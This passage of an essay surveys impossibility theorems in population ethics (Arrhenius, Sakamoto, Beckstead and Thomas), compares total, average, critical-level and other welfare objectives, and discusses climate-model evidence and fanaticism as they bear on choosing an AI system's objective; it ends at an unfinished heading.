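The conditions also differ. Eckersley's version of Dominance compares each person with a counterpart in the other population. Arrhenius's applies only if the worst-off person in one population is better off than the best-off person in the other, so it doesn't rank two people at welfare levels 60 and 20 against two at 50 and 10. Eckersley's priority condition concerns whether creating *n* excellent lives can compensate for one person's loss, whereas Arrhenius's compares two additions of the same size.

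Eckersley's list, read literally, doesn't amount to an impossibility. A critical-level view with a constant of 20 avoids all six of his conclusions, because it never prefers adding tortured people to adding people at welfare level 50. But it doesn't avoid the Sadistic Conclusion as Arrhenius defines it. Although a footnote suggests that Eckersley had the weaker claim in mind, Arrhenius's wording is the better one for testing a proposed objective.

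Every additive ranking, which counts each life as its welfare minus a constant *c*, implies either the Repugnant or the Sadistic Conclusion. If *c* is zero or negative, every life barely worth living adds to the sum, so enough of them outweigh any population of very happy people, which is the Repugnant Conclusion. If *c* is positive, people with welfare between zero and *c* lower the sum, and adding enough of them lowers it by more than adding one person in agony, which is the Sadistic Conclusion. With *c* at 20, adding 1,000 people at 10 lowers the sum by 10,000, but adding one person at −100 lowers it by only 120. Giving extra weight to the worse-off before adding doesn't avoid this. Designers who accept the premises for adding up welfare can therefore choose only which of the two conclusions to accept.

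The 2000 theorem relies on completeness, as Arrhenius acknowledges. If the Repugnant Conclusion is false and every pair of populations is comparable, then some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living. This does not follow if some pairs are not comparable. The theorem also poses no problem for anyone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, as several philosophers do.

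### Arrhenius's theorem of 2011

Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, removes both of these ways out. He replaces the Repugnant Conclusion with a worse one, the Very Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that, for any equal population with very high welfare and any number of people with very negative welfare, a population made up of those suffering people and enough people with very low positive welfare is better than the equal population.

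Suppose 1,000 people at −100 join the million people in Z. On the total view, the result is worth 1,100,000, compared with 100,000 for A. Even if each unit of negative welfare counted ten times as much, the population with the suffering people would still rank higher, at 200,000.

The theorem of 2011 has five conditions:

- Egalitarian Dominance: an equal population is better than any other of the same size in which everyone is below its level. This condition makes the ranking respond to how well people live.
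- General Non-Extreme Priority: lifting enough people from lives barely worth living to excellent lives makes up for a slight loss to one other person, whatever that person's level. This excludes absolute priority for the worse-off.
- Non-Elitism: a slight loss to one person is made up for if enough worse-off people rise to the level that person falls to. This excludes absolute priority for the better-off.
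- Weak Non-Sadism: for some negative level and some number of lives at that level, adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding those lives. The number may be huge and the lives hideous, so this condition is much easier to accept than a complete ban on the Sadistic Conclusion.
- Weak Quality Addition: whatever population already exists, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding a certain number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living. A ranking that meets this condition avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

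The proof compares five populations, P to T. Lives at levels 1, 2 and 3 are all barely worth living. Each population in the table is at least as good as the one above it.

| Population | Who is in it | Conditions used |
|---|---|---|
| P | Everyone at 3 | |
| Q | A small group at 3, and some excellent lives | Weak Quality Addition and General Non-Extreme Priority |
| R | The excellent lives from Q, with further excellent lives and some terrible ones replacing the group at 3 | General Non-Extreme Priority |
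| S | All the excellent lives from R, with a vast number of lives at 1 replacing the terrible ones | Weak Non-Sadism |
| T | Everyone at 1 or 2, with the same number of people as P | Non-Elitism |

By transitivity, T is at least as good as P. But everyone in P is at 3 and nobody in T is above 2, so by Egalitarian Dominance P is better than T. This is a contradiction, so no ranking can meet all five conditions.

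Applying Non-Elitism repeatedly leads from S to T. First, one person drops from 100 to 99 while enough people at 1 rise to 99. Then everyone at 99 drops to 98 while many more people at 1 rise to 98. This continues until the whole group is at 2. Each round needs more people than the last, so S must contain a vast number of people at 1. Repeating General Non-Extreme Priority leads from Q to R in the same way. Some of the people at 3 fall by slight steps to terrible lives, and at each step additional people rise from 3 to excellent lives.

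The comparison of P with Q is the least obvious. By Weak Quality Addition, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding a few terrible lives and any number of lives at 3. By General Non-Extreme Priority, adding those terrible lives along with enough excellent ones is at least as good as adding the same total number of lives at 3. Together, the two conditions imply that adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding any number of lives at 3.

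That reasoning also excludes the ordinary Repugnant Conclusion, so accepting that conclusion is not enough to escape the theorem. Arrhenius observes that someone might accept the ordinary conclusion but reject the very repugnant version because they give suffering more weight than happiness. Such a person has to give up General Non-Extreme Priority and hold that, at some level of welfare, a slight loss to one person can outweigh raising any number of others from barely tolerable to excellent lives.

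Thomas found a mistake in Arrhenius's published proof. Arrhenius's version of Weak Quality Addition allows the terrible lives to differ for each existing population. In the proof, he chooses them for one population and keeps them after adding excellent lives to it, although the condition might then require different ones. Thomas repairs the theorem by strengthening the condition slightly, so that a single choice of terrible lives must work for every existing population. Thomas thinks a ranking that violates the new condition is not much less repugnant than one that violates the original, and the damage to the theorem does seem small.

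The 2011 theorem requires a transitive ranking but not a complete one. An incomplete ranking can leave some pairs in the table unranked, but it then violates conditions that require one member of the pair to be at least as good as the other. This violation may be milder than ranking the pair the wrong way round.

A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, suggest giving up transitivity instead. Arrhenius replies that the theorems can be restated without transitivity, as claims about what a person ought to choose. The restated theorems lead to a situation in which every available action is wrong, which is no better than a cyclic ranking for a system that has to act.

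Better information about welfare doesn't help either. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that individual preferences can't be combined into a satisfactory social ranking, and the usual way to avoid this result is to allow comparisons of welfare between people. Arrhenius points out that his theorem holds even if everyone's welfare can be measured and compared exactly.

### Whether welfare changes in slight steps

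Non-Elitism seems compelling because the better-off person loses only slightly, but the proof uses it to bring people down from excellent lives to lives barely worth living. This works only if a finite number of slight steps separates the two. Thornley (2021), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology*, uses the name Finite Fine-Grainedness for the assumption that a finite series of slight decreases leads from a very positive welfare level to a very negative one. Thomas takes a slight step to be something like the benefit of eating one gram of chocolate.

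The simplest of Arrhenius's theorems shows how much depends on this assumption. One of its conditions is that a large enough increase in numbers makes up for a slight fall in everyone's welfare. Suppose that doubling the population always makes up for a fall of one point. Starting from 1,000 people at welfare 100, 98 doublings lead to a population of about 3 × 10^32 people at welfare 2, which must be at least as good as the original population. But if, somewhere between 100 and 2, a life loses something that no number of lesser goods can replace, that one-point fall isn't slight, and the condition doesn't apply to it.

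Several philosophers believe in goods of that kind. In *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, Carlson (2015) quotes Parfit's comparison between a century of ecstasy and a "drab eternity" of Muzak and potatoes. Parfit thought each day of the drab eternity would have some constant value for him, but no number of such days could be as good as the century. James Griffin similarly thought fifty years with close relationships, understanding and real accomplishment could outrank any number of years barely worth living.

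Carlson turns this idea into a ranking that meets all five conditions of the 2011 theorem. The ranking gives each life two numbers, one for superior goods and one for ordinary goods. It compares lives by their superior goods first and uses ordinary goods only to break ties, so a life at (1, 0) is better than one at (0, 1,000,000). It compares populations in the same way, using the total of each number. A difference between two lives is slight only if they have the same amount of superior goods.

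Non-Elitism then covers a fall from (5, 3) to (5, 2), and the ranking satisfies it, since bringing other people up to (5, 2) more than makes up for the loss. But no number of such falls reduces anyone's superior goods from 5 to 0. If the excellent lives in S contain superior goods and the lives in T don't, T is worse than S, which breaks the cycle. In the three-population example, Z is not better than A+ under a ranking of this kind, because the thousand people lose superior goods and the others gain only ordinary ones.

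Arrhenius defended the assumption that a finite series of slight steps connects any two welfare levels. He argued that welfare levels are unlikely to be infinitely finely divided, so if two lives are close enough in welfare, no life falls between them. Carlson shows that this isn't sufficient. Suppose welfare levels are pairs of whole numbers, ranked by the first number, with the second breaking ties. Every level then has a next one up, such as (0, 2) after (0, 1). Yet there are infinitely many levels between (0, 1) and (1, 1), and no finite series of slight steps connects them.

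It is harder to say whether welfare has this structure. Love, autonomy and knowledge all seem to come in degrees, so one might expect a life to lose them a little at a time. Carlson suggests that no single good needs to be superior. An excellent life may require a combination of pleasure, friendship, knowledge and freedom, so a life that lacks one of them could reach that level only by gaining a new kind of good, which would not be a slight change. This is not entirely convincing, because a life without friendship might gain one friendly conversation, which is a new kind of good but not a large improvement. Carlson admits that the theory needs a lot more work.

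Still, the assumption that finitely many slight steps can bridge any difference in welfare has an awkward implication. Suppose a life contains only mild pleasure, and each extra second adds the same amount of welfare. On this assumption, a long enough life of this kind is at least as good as the best life imaginable. Carlson finds it very plausible that no amount of mild pleasure would make a life that good. People who agree with him have a reason to reject the assumption, and with it the proof of the 2011 theorem. Thomas's short proof from Inequality Aversion doesn't explicitly need slight steps, but Carlson argues that Inequality Aversion is then doubtful, because it implies that giving each member of a large enough population one more second of mild pleasure is at least as good as raising a great many of them to the best life imaginable.

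### Slight steps in probability

Thornley tries to rule out this way of avoiding the theorems by considering risk. Outcomes are rarely certain, so what matters in practice is how a ranking treats prospects. Even if superior goods don't come in small amounts, the chance of losing them can change by small amounts, so Thornley replaces the slight losses in Arrhenius's conditions with slight increases in the chance of a larger loss.

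Suppose one person has a life at (1, 0), and an action would raise the chance that they fall to (0, 0) by one in a billion. In exchange, any number of other people who have only ordinary goods would gain more of them. This seems worthwhile if enough people gain. But making the same exchange a billion times makes the loss certain, which restores the chain of comparisons from excellent lives down to modest ones. A ranking that compares expected superior goods first has to refuse even the first exchange, because the risk lowers the expected amount of superior goods by a billionth and no quantity of ordinary goods can compensate.

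In a comment on Thornley's post, MichaelStJules proposed a ranking meant to withstand this argument. It counts superior goods in whole units, then adds a score for the total of ordinary goods, compressed so that the score never varies by as much as one unit. This ranks populations exactly as Carlson's view does when outcomes are certain. Under uncertainty, the system compares expected scores, so a small risk to superior goods can be worth taking for enough ordinary goods.

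Thornley replied that this ranking still violates his conditions, because they require one fixed increase in risk that is acceptable whatever the rest of the population is like. For example, the ranking might compress the total of ordinary goods by taking its arctangent and dividing by π. If the total is 0, adding ordinary goods can raise the score by almost 0.5, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a superior unit can be worth taking. If the total is already 1,000, the score can rise by only about 0.0003, so no additional amount of ordinary goods justifies the same risk.

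The reader answered that the demand for a fixed increase in risk is not very intuitive, and that the proof relies heavily on it because it comes close to requiring separability. Thornley said this sounded right. Arrhenius's conditions already included some of this demand. As Thomas notes, the proofs would fail if the number of people who must gain under General Non-Extreme Priority could vary with the rest of the population.

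The extension to risk is therefore strongest against people who believe in superior goods and accept separability. They can't use the compressed score, because under it the welfare of ancient Egyptians could determine whether a risk is worth taking today. People who reject separability can use it, but they must then explain why a risk that is acceptable in a small population becomes unacceptable in a large one.

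### Coherent rankings that fail a condition

Arrhenius's theorem establishes that five conditions are jointly inconsistent, given that welfare changes in slight steps. He concludes that at least one of our considered moral beliefs must be false. He adds that we seem forced to say that no moral theory can be justified, since a justified theory has to be consistent. This second claim goes too far, because the theorem doesn't establish that any particular ranking is inconsistent. The total view, for instance, is coherent and meets every condition except Weak Quality Addition. A person who stops believing in that condition can consistently hold the total view and the other four.

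Thornley himself thinks we should accept both the Repugnant and the Very Repugnant Conclusions because every alternative is worse. Dean Spears, whose work with Zuber on population risk supports additive rankings, replied that philosophers should stop writing as if a satisfactory theory had to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, since a satisfactory theory is possible without that requirement. But if a satisfactory theory must meet all five of Arrhenius's conditions, and welfare changes in slight steps, no transitive ranking is satisfactory.

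## What each consistent objective has to accept

A designer who wants one ranking of all populations has to choose which firm judgement the ranking will violate. Three populations illustrate the choice: A (1,000 people at welfare 100), A+ (1,000 at 101 and 999,000 at 1) and Z (1,000,000 at 1.2). No consistent ranking can satisfy all three of these judgements: A+ is no worse than A, Z is better than A+, and Z is not better than A. Each of the five objectives in the table below violates exactly one of them.

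Two of the five are new here. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng's variable-value view multiplies mean welfare by a factor that rises with each extra person but never passes a ceiling. The philosopher Theodore Sider described a rank-discounted view, which ranks lives from best-off to worst-off and adds up their welfare, giving each life less weight than the one before it. Both need a constant *k* between 0 and 1, set here at 0.9. The smaller *k* is, the faster the weight given to each extra person falls.

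| Objective | Formula for *n* people at levels u₁ to uₙ | A | A+ | Z | Judgement rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ | 100,000 | 1,100,000 | 1,200,000 | Z is not better than A |
| Average | total ÷ n | 100 | 1.1 | 1.2 | A+ is no worse than A |
| Critical level of 10 | (u₁ − 10) + … + (uₙ − 10) | 90,000 | −8,900,000 | −8,800,000 | A+ is no worse than A |
| Variable-value (Ng) | (1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹) × average | 1,000 | 11 | 12 | A+ is no worse than A |
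| Rank-discounted (Sider) | u₁ + ku₂ + k²u₃ + …, best-off first | 1,000 | 1,010 | 12 | Z is better than A+ |

### Average welfare and Ng's compromise

The average view ranks A first because the 999,000 extra people in A+ pull the mean down. It also implies a harsh form of the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose a designer can add either a thousand people at 90 or ten people at −100 to population A. Adding the thousand lowers the mean to 95, while adding the ten lowers it only to about 98, so the average view ranks creating ten people in agony as the better choice.

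The average view also gives bad results when most lives are bad. Arrhenius recalls a case of Parfit's in which sadistic tyrants make most people's lives much worse than nothing, and truthfully promise that any new children will suffer slightly less. The average view implies that these people ought to have children, since each birth raises the average. The view is attractive in a world where everyone lives well because it favours better lives without making a larger population a goal, but that gives no reason to want more people who suffer slightly less than their neighbours.

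Ng wanted to keep the attractive features of both the total and average views. With *k* at 0.9, his size factor is 1 for one person, 1.9 for two and 2.71 for three, and it never passes 10. In a small population, extra people raise the factor almost in proportion to their number, so the ranking resembles the total view. In a large population, the factor has almost stopped rising, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the mean. Ng avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because, past a certain size, no number of extra people can make up for a fall in the mean.

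Arrhenius shows that the view still leads to the Sadistic Conclusion, even with very few people. Suppose one person exists, at welfare 100. Adding two people at 1 brings the mean down to 34, for a score of 34 times 2.71, or about 92. Adding one person at −1 brings the mean down to 49.5, for a score of 49.5 times 1.9, or about 94, so adding the unhappy life ranks higher. On this view, adding an unhappy life can even be better than adding no one. If the only person alive is at −100, adding a second at −5 raises the score from −100 to −99.75.

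Ng admits that his view sometimes counts the addition of happy people as a loss. He replies that if *k* is close to one, this happens only in less compelling cases, where the new people are much worse off than the others or the existing population is already very large. But Arrhenius points out in a note that the closer *k* is to one, the more the view behaves like the total view. With *k* at 0.999999, A scores about 100,000, A+ about 695,000 and Z about 759,000, so Z ranks first. The view still avoids the Repugnant Conclusion as defined, because any number of people at 1.2 together score at most 1.2 million, while a million people at 100 score about 63 million. But that will do little to satisfy someone who objects to preferring Z to A.

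### Discounting lives by their rank

Sider's view is the only one of the five that ranks A+ first. It lists everyone with positive welfare from best-off to worst-off, counts the first person's welfare in full, and multiplies the second person's by *k*, the third's by *k*², and so on. People with negative welfare go in a separate list that starts with the worst-off. Adding happy people never lowers the score, however small their welfare. The view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because the weights shrink so fast that the lives in Z add up to only 12.

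The drawback is a bias towards the best-off. Two people at 50 score 50 plus 45, or 95. If one rises to 60 and the other falls to 39, the score is 60 plus 35.1, or 95.1, so the view ranks the unequal pair higher although total welfare has fallen. For any equal population of two or more people with positive welfare, there is a less equal population with lower total welfare that the view ranks higher.

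Arrhenius adds an example, which he credits to Krister Bykvist, of a world where everyone's life is full of illness and pain. It has 100 people at −100, and the choice is whether to add one more at −100 along with one person at 1. The new sufferer comes last on the list of people with negative welfare and lowers the score by only about 0.003. The person at 1 comes first on the list of people with positive welfare and raises the score by a full point, so creating the pair is an improvement on Sider's view.

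Sider declined to defend the view because of what it implies about distribution. He offered it as a sign that a better compromise might be close. Arrhenius presents his 2000 theorem as a response to that hope.

### Subtracting a critical level

The critical-level view is the main alternative to the total view for designers who accept the argument for adding up welfare. If the constant subtracted from each life's welfare is 10, every life in Z counts as −8.8, so no number of such lives can outweigh A.

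The same subtraction leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. Adding one life at −50 lowers the score by 60, so it ranks above adding 100 lives at 9, which lowers the score by 100.

Defenders of the view can reply that this conclusion's name is unfair. The view counts the suffering life as bad, and far worse than any one of the others. But if adding a life at 9 makes things slightly worse, it is not surprising that adding a hundred of them can do more harm than adding one terrible life. Sakamoto (2022), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, notes that a complete ban on the Sadistic Conclusion may seem too strong, because it forbids preferring one life just below zero to lives just above zero, however many there are.

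This reply depends on the premise that a life at 9 makes the world worse, and another of Arrhenius's objections challenges that premise more strongly. Suppose that 100 people would live at 5 if they stayed childless, but that if they had 200 children, all 300 people would live at 8. The larger population has a higher total, a higher mean and no inequality, and each person in it is better off than anyone in the smaller one. The critical-level view still ranks it lower, at −600 against −500. This seems to me more serious than the Sadistic Conclusion, because the number of people and the quality of their lives don't conflict here.

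Choosing a different constant does not remove the difficulty. With the constant at 10, slightly more than 900,000 people at 10.1 are better than A, so anyone who finds a life at 10.1 drab still faces the Repugnant Conclusion, at a higher welfare level. Raising the constant means that the lives in the larger population must be better, but it also gives negative scores to more lives that are good for the people who live them. Even with the constant at 10, one person at exactly 10 scores zero and so ranks above a million people at 9.9. Sakamoto proves that both results follow from separability, given mild conditions on equality and welfare, if there is at least one case where adding a person leaves things exactly as good as before.

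### A proposal that avoids both conclusions

Sakamoto also constructs a complete ranking that avoids both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusions. Its score has two parts. The first is the total of people's welfare, passed through a function that always rises but never exceeds a fixed limit. The second is the geometric mean of their welfare, which is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* people's welfare levels. If anyone's welfare is zero or below, the second part is zero.

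The function in the first part can be the arctangent, which never reaches 1.58. A then scores about 101.6, A+ about 2.6 and Z about 2.8. A population with everyone at welfare 1, however large, cannot score more than about 2.6, so the objective avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. It also avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, because adding anyone with negative welfare lowers the first part and makes the second part zero. Adding people with positive welfare raises the first part and leaves the second above zero, unless somebody was already at zero or below.

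Under this ranking, gains to other people cannot compensate for a single life at the neutral level. A trillion people at 100 score about 101.6. Adding one person at zero drops the score to about 1.6, which is lower than the score of a million people at 1, and no improvement in the lives of the trillion can raise it. The ranking also fails the priority condition in Arrhenius's 2000 theorem, because no number of excellent lives makes up for one that is slightly bad.

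Sakamoto proves that this difficulty is not specific to the formula. If a ranking never prefers adding unhappy people to adding happy ones, whatever their numbers, then adding one person just above zero is at least as good as adding a million just below it, and adding a million just above zero is at least as good as adding one just below. If the ranking is also continuous, so that tiny changes in welfare don't cause jumps, adding one person at zero must be exactly as good as adding a million at zero. Suppose that large enough gains to the existing people could make up for adding one person at zero. The same gains would then make up for adding any number of people at zero. Sharing the welfare equally among everyone would make things no worse. With enough newcomers, this leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, that a huge population barely above zero is better than the original one. The proof does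 not use completeness, so an incomplete ranking has the same difficulty.

Sakamoto's second ranking gives up continuity instead. It compares populations by their suffering first and uses happiness only to break ties, so one life slightly below zero outweighs any gain to happy people. He calls his own solutions unacceptable, and gives the example of a galaxy of trillions of happy people whose value one neutral life would ruin. These solutions are useful because they show exactly which further condition a designer would have to give up.

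### The case for the Repugnant Conclusion

The total view has none of these defects. Under it, adding a happy life is never a loss, adding an unhappy one is never a gain, and a smaller sum is never better because it is less equally distributed. It conflicts only with the judgement that Z is not better than A, which several philosophers think is wrong. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* (Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears, 2021) lists Michael Huemer and Torbjörn Tännsjö among those who hold that the conclusion only appears repugnant, or appears so because people misunderstand it.

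People may misjudge Z because nobody can picture a million lives as a thousand times more than a thousand. When they compare A with Z, they may be comparing one life in A with one life in Z. The judgements that lead from A to A+ and from A+ to Z rely less on imagination, which is a reason to trust them more. This argument has some force, but many people keep their view of Z even after seeing the totals. They think the lives in A contain something that more lives like those in Z do not replace.

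People may also misjudge what a life barely worth living is like. If they imagine a miserable life, they are imagining one below the neutral level, and Z contains no such lives. Arrhenius agrees that the force of the conclusion depends on how we understand a life worth living, and that theories of welfare draw the line in different places. A hedonist, who measures welfare by pleasure and pain, would count a life of a few happy days as worth living, while someone who thinks welfare also requires achievement or friendship might not. But Arrhenius doubts that the problem depends on exactly where the line falls. If we draw it higher, the people in Z live better, but they are still far worse off than the people in A.

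Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears offer a different defence. They extend the Repugnant Conclusion to choices in which other people exist whatever happens, and argue that all the most commonly discussed ways of adding up or averaging welfare then imply some instance of it. If so, the conclusion cannot count against the total view in particular. For example, suppose 1,000 people at −100 exist in any case. Adding the people of A brings the mean to 0, but adding the people of Z brings it to about 1.1, so the average view ranks adding Z higher.

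Two replies weaken the argument. Sakamoto finds the extended version less clearly counterintuitive than the original, and Arrhenius concludes that a requirement that excludes so many views is too strong to impose. The critical-level view with a constant of 10 also prefers adding A to adding Z no matter who else exists, since unaffected people don't change an additive ranking.

In 2021 Stéphane Zuber and co-authors took the more modest position, as Sakamoto reports, that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion should not be the main or exclusive aim in the search for an acceptable view. A person can follow this advice about method and still believe that A is better than Z. But it matters for the design of an objective, because it removes the presumption that the total view is ruled out from the start.

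None of these defences deals properly with the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which Arrhenius and colleagues count as a drawback of the whole approach. The outcome it describes includes people with very negative welfare, so nobody can say that we dislike it because we underrate how good those people's lives are. A defender of the total view has to accept that enough modest happiness for some people makes up for torment for others.

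Eckersley argues that, whoever is right, it would be irresponsible for now to build a disputed answer into a deployed system. He thinks compromises are no safer. A designer might combine total welfare, average welfare and the avoidance of suffering in a weighted score, let rival theories vote in an imaginary parliament, or use a function that mostly follows whichever of the three aims is doing worst. Each compromise must still set how much of one aim to give up for another, and the theorems still apply to all of them.

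His objection therefore applies to every objective in the table and to Sakamoto's. How much designers would gain by doing without a complete ranking depends partly on how often the disputed conclusions affect real decisions.

### Climate models as a test

Climate economics offers some evidence, because its standard models already maximise a score over future populations. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) says that maximising expected social welfare is the most common approach in the field, and gives William Nordhaus's model DICE as a prominent example. DICE compares the cost of cutting emissions now with the damage from warming later. Such models also give the social cost of carbon, which is the damage in today's money from emitting one more ton. If the extra ton lowers the model's score by *M*, and taking one dollar from people today lowers it by *m*, the social cost of carbon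 is *M*/*m* dollars.

The standard score is a version of the total view, as Fleurbaey, Ferranna and colleagues explain in *The Social Cost of Carbon* (2018). It converts each person's consumption into a welfare number, adds up the numbers for everyone alive in a period, and divides the sum by (1 + ρ)ᵗ, where *t* is how far away the period is and ρ is a discount rate, usually between 0.1% and 1.5% a year. The models treat each period as a separate generation, so they do not measure whole lives. Ethical choices in this formula can greatly change the result. Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern made similar assumptions about the climate but estimated the social cost of carbon at about $8 and $85 a ton, respectively, mainly because they discounted the future differently.

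The figure has lost its official standing in the United States for now. According to Kemp and Van Doren's *How Should We Value the Future?* (2025), an executive order signed just after President Trump's second inauguration directs federal agencies to stop considering it when they assess regulations.

Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*, ran DICE with two objectives, each under several projections of world population. One objective was the standard discounted total of welfare. The other was the discounted sum of each period's average welfare. Moving from the United Nations' low projection to its high one raised the best carbon price for 2025 by 85% under the total objective and by 5% under the average one.

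This is because the total objective gives more weight to periods with more people. If the population grows by 1% a year and the discount rate is 1.5%, the weight on average welfare falls by about 0.5% a year under the total objective, compared with 1.5% under the average objective regardless of population size. The researchers found that switching between the two projections under the total objective had about the same effect as changing the discount rate from 0.1% to 1.5%, roughly the whole range that climate economists debate.

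The researchers' average objective gives a period with ten billion people no more weight than one with five billion, whereas the average view divides by everyone who ever lives, so these results do not show that the total and average views disagree about carbon prices. If the future population is the same under every policy, dividing by everyone who ever lives cannot change which policy scores highest. In the study's supplement, a discounted average of this kind gives the same results as the total objective. Changing the critical level does not change the carbon price either, because the model subtracts the constant the same number of times under every policy. For a fixed population, then, the total, average and critical-level views agree about carbon prices as long as they discount the future in the same way.

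The average and total objectives disagree sharply about which population would be better. Scovronick and colleagues set the value of the United Nations' medium projection, with the best climate policy for it, at 100. On the standard settings, the high projection scored 99.5 under the average objective and the low one scored 100.6. Under the total objective, they scored 192.3 and 40.4. The size of the gap under the total objective depends on where the model sets the neutral level, which in DICE corresponds to an income of $3,775 per person a year. With a high enough critical level, the low projection would score higher than the high one.

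This exposed a conflict in existing advice. Many writers recommend slower population growth to limit climate change, but a standard model supports that advice only with something like the average objective, and the leading models all use the total. Under the total objective, with warming held to a fixed target, moving from the medium to the low population projection reduced the near-term cost of cutting emissions by tens of billions of dollars a year, more than enough to pay for education and family planning programmes that could bring the change about. The smaller population still ranked far lower, because the lost lives counted for much more than the money. Other benefits of slower growth, which DICE leaves out, might change that ranking.

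DICE takes population as an input and calculates a carbon price for that number of people, so this disagreement cannot change how many people exist in the model. An AI system that could influence births or create digital minds would be choosing that number.

Arrhenius and colleagues are more hopeful that policy can do without an answer. They describe a programme that improves education and social status for young women in poor countries. The women live better and have fewer children, and warming slows. If the reduced climate threat also allows more good lives in later centuries than the programme prevents in this one, both the total and the average rise, and the programme is better on every plausible view. This conclusion depends mostly on the condition about later centuries. In the DICE runs, where the low projection simply has fewer people, the change scored worse under the total objective.

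They accept that agreement about the best option is not always enough. A politician weighing climate policy against health care needs to know how much worse the second-best option is, and the views differ on that. Animals may be a harder case. In many wild species, population size changes with conditions while average welfare stays within a narrow range, so if animals count, maximizing total welfare and maximizing average welfare could lead to very different choices.

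They also suggest restricting the moral conditions to populations that could actually exist. The upper limit can be high, for example 10⁵⁸ people, an estimate of how many simulated lives the energy in the universe could support. An objective could then match the total view up to the limit and leave the ranking of larger populations unspecified. It would not imply the Repugnant Conclusion, which concerns populations of any size. But it would still rank Z above A, because Z's million people are within the limit. The same applies to Sakamoto's smaller example, in which the total view prefers 101 people at welfare 1 to ten people at welfare 10.

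## Unlimited populations and very small probabilities

Maximising expected total welfare satisfies the four axioms of expected utility if there are limits on how many people a decision could create and on how well or badly they could live. The total view sets no limit on the number of people. Without such a limit, it still ranks any two finite populations, but there are problems with how it ranks gambles.

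### A plan with no finite expected value

Suppose all the lives are equally good, so that a system can simply count them. It could toss a fair coin until it lands heads, then create 2ᵏ people, where *k* is the number of tosses. There is a 1/2 chance of two people, a 1/4 chance of four, a 1/8 chance of eight, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected number of people, so that number has no finite value. *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, an online encyclopedia entry, traces the puzzle to Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1713. In the usual version, the prize is money rather than lives.

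*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) gives an argument that needs the formula for expected value only for finite gambles, so it can be used even if the formula doesn't apply to the full plan. Suppose a shortened plan creates nobody if the first *n* tosses all land tails. Its expected number of people is exactly *n*, so it is as good as *n* lives for certain. The full plan never does worse than the shortened one and sometimes does better, so it is better than *n* lives for certain, however large *n* is. But the full plan always creates a finite number of people, so it ranks above every one of its own possible results.

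The continuity axiom fails here. Ten lives for certain rank between creating nobody and the coin-toss plan, so continuity requires some mixture of those two to be exactly as good as ten lives. But even a one-in-a-million chance of the plan is better than ten lives for certain. Even if we cut the plan off after 20 million tosses, it is worth 20 million lives, and a one-in-a-million chance of it is worth 20. The same reasoning works for any chance above zero, and a zero chance creates nobody, so no mixture is exactly as good as ten lives.

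Completeness is also in doubt if the system compares plans only by their expected totals. In the philosopher Mark Colyvan's variant, the plan creates one more person than the original however the coin lands. The variant is plainly better, but the expected totals don't distinguish the two plans because both are infinite.

A designer could add a rule for such cases, but Russell and Isaacs describe a further problem that leads to a guaranteed loss. In a version with lives, a system has plan A ready and could switch to plan B, which depends on a different coin and comes with 100 extra lives. Preparing to switch uses resources that would have supported 50 people. The switch looks worthwhile, so the system spends the resources. It then learns that B would create 16 people, or 116 with the extra lives. Plan A is better than a guaranteed 116 lives, so the system keeps A and has lost 50 lives for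 nothing. This would have happened whatever it learned about B.

Defenders of independence often argue that people who violate it choose losing strategies of this sort. Russell and Isaacs hold that the same argument supports an equivalent rule for mixtures of infinitely many lotteries, and the system in the example violates that rule. Mogensen (2023) explains the consequence for population ethics in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. When there are infinitely many possible outcomes, natural extensions of the axioms require utility to have an upper and a lower bound. Total welfare has neither, so a system that obeys the extended axioms cannot use it as its utility function.

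### Ten billion lives or one chance in a trillion

A second difficulty arises even when every sum is finite. Suppose a system can either create 10 billion good lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating 10³⁰, and otherwise create nobody. The expected number of lives under the gamble is 10¹⁸, which is 100 million times larger, so a system that maximises expected total welfare will gamble, even though it will almost certainly create nobody. This preference is coherent, and the objection to it is moral.

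*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that abandoning expected value doesn't remove the difficulty. A system that is certain to create 10 billion lives might be offered a trade that multiplies the number of lives by ten and the probability of creating them by 0.999. Refusing seems far too cautious. The system can then make the same trade again, and each new trade looks as good as the last. After 50,000 trades, the chance of creating anyone is less than one in 10²¹. If every trade is an improvement and the ranking is transitive, this last gamble is better than the original 10 billion certain lives.

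Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking gambles either gives up transitivity or has at least one of two features:

- Recklessness: for any finite number of lives and any chance above zero, there is some larger finite number such that the chance of it is better than the smaller number for certain.
- Timidity: in some cases, no finite increase in the number of lives makes up for a slight fall in the probability of getting them.

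A designer who wants an AI system to maximise a single ranking can't give up transitivity, so the ranking must be either reckless or timid. A system with a reckless ranking can refuse the gamble on 10³⁰ lives, but it must accept a gamble with the same odds on some larger number.

Some philosophers accept recklessness. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that every way of avoiding it is worse. Our intuitions may be a poor guide to numbers of this size. Russell and Isaacs cite an experiment in which people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000. But recklessness is a problem even for someone who distrusts these intuitions, because Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless ranking allows a version of the coin-toss plan. Either that plan is better than each of its possible results, or it can be worse than an alternative that never turns out better.

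Probabilities this small are also hard to estimate in practice. Nobody can use ordinary evidence to distinguish one chance in a trillion from one in a thousand trillion, yet the expected number of lives differs by a factor of a thousand. A reckless system's choices could therefore depend mostly on errors in its estimates.

### What a bounded objective costs

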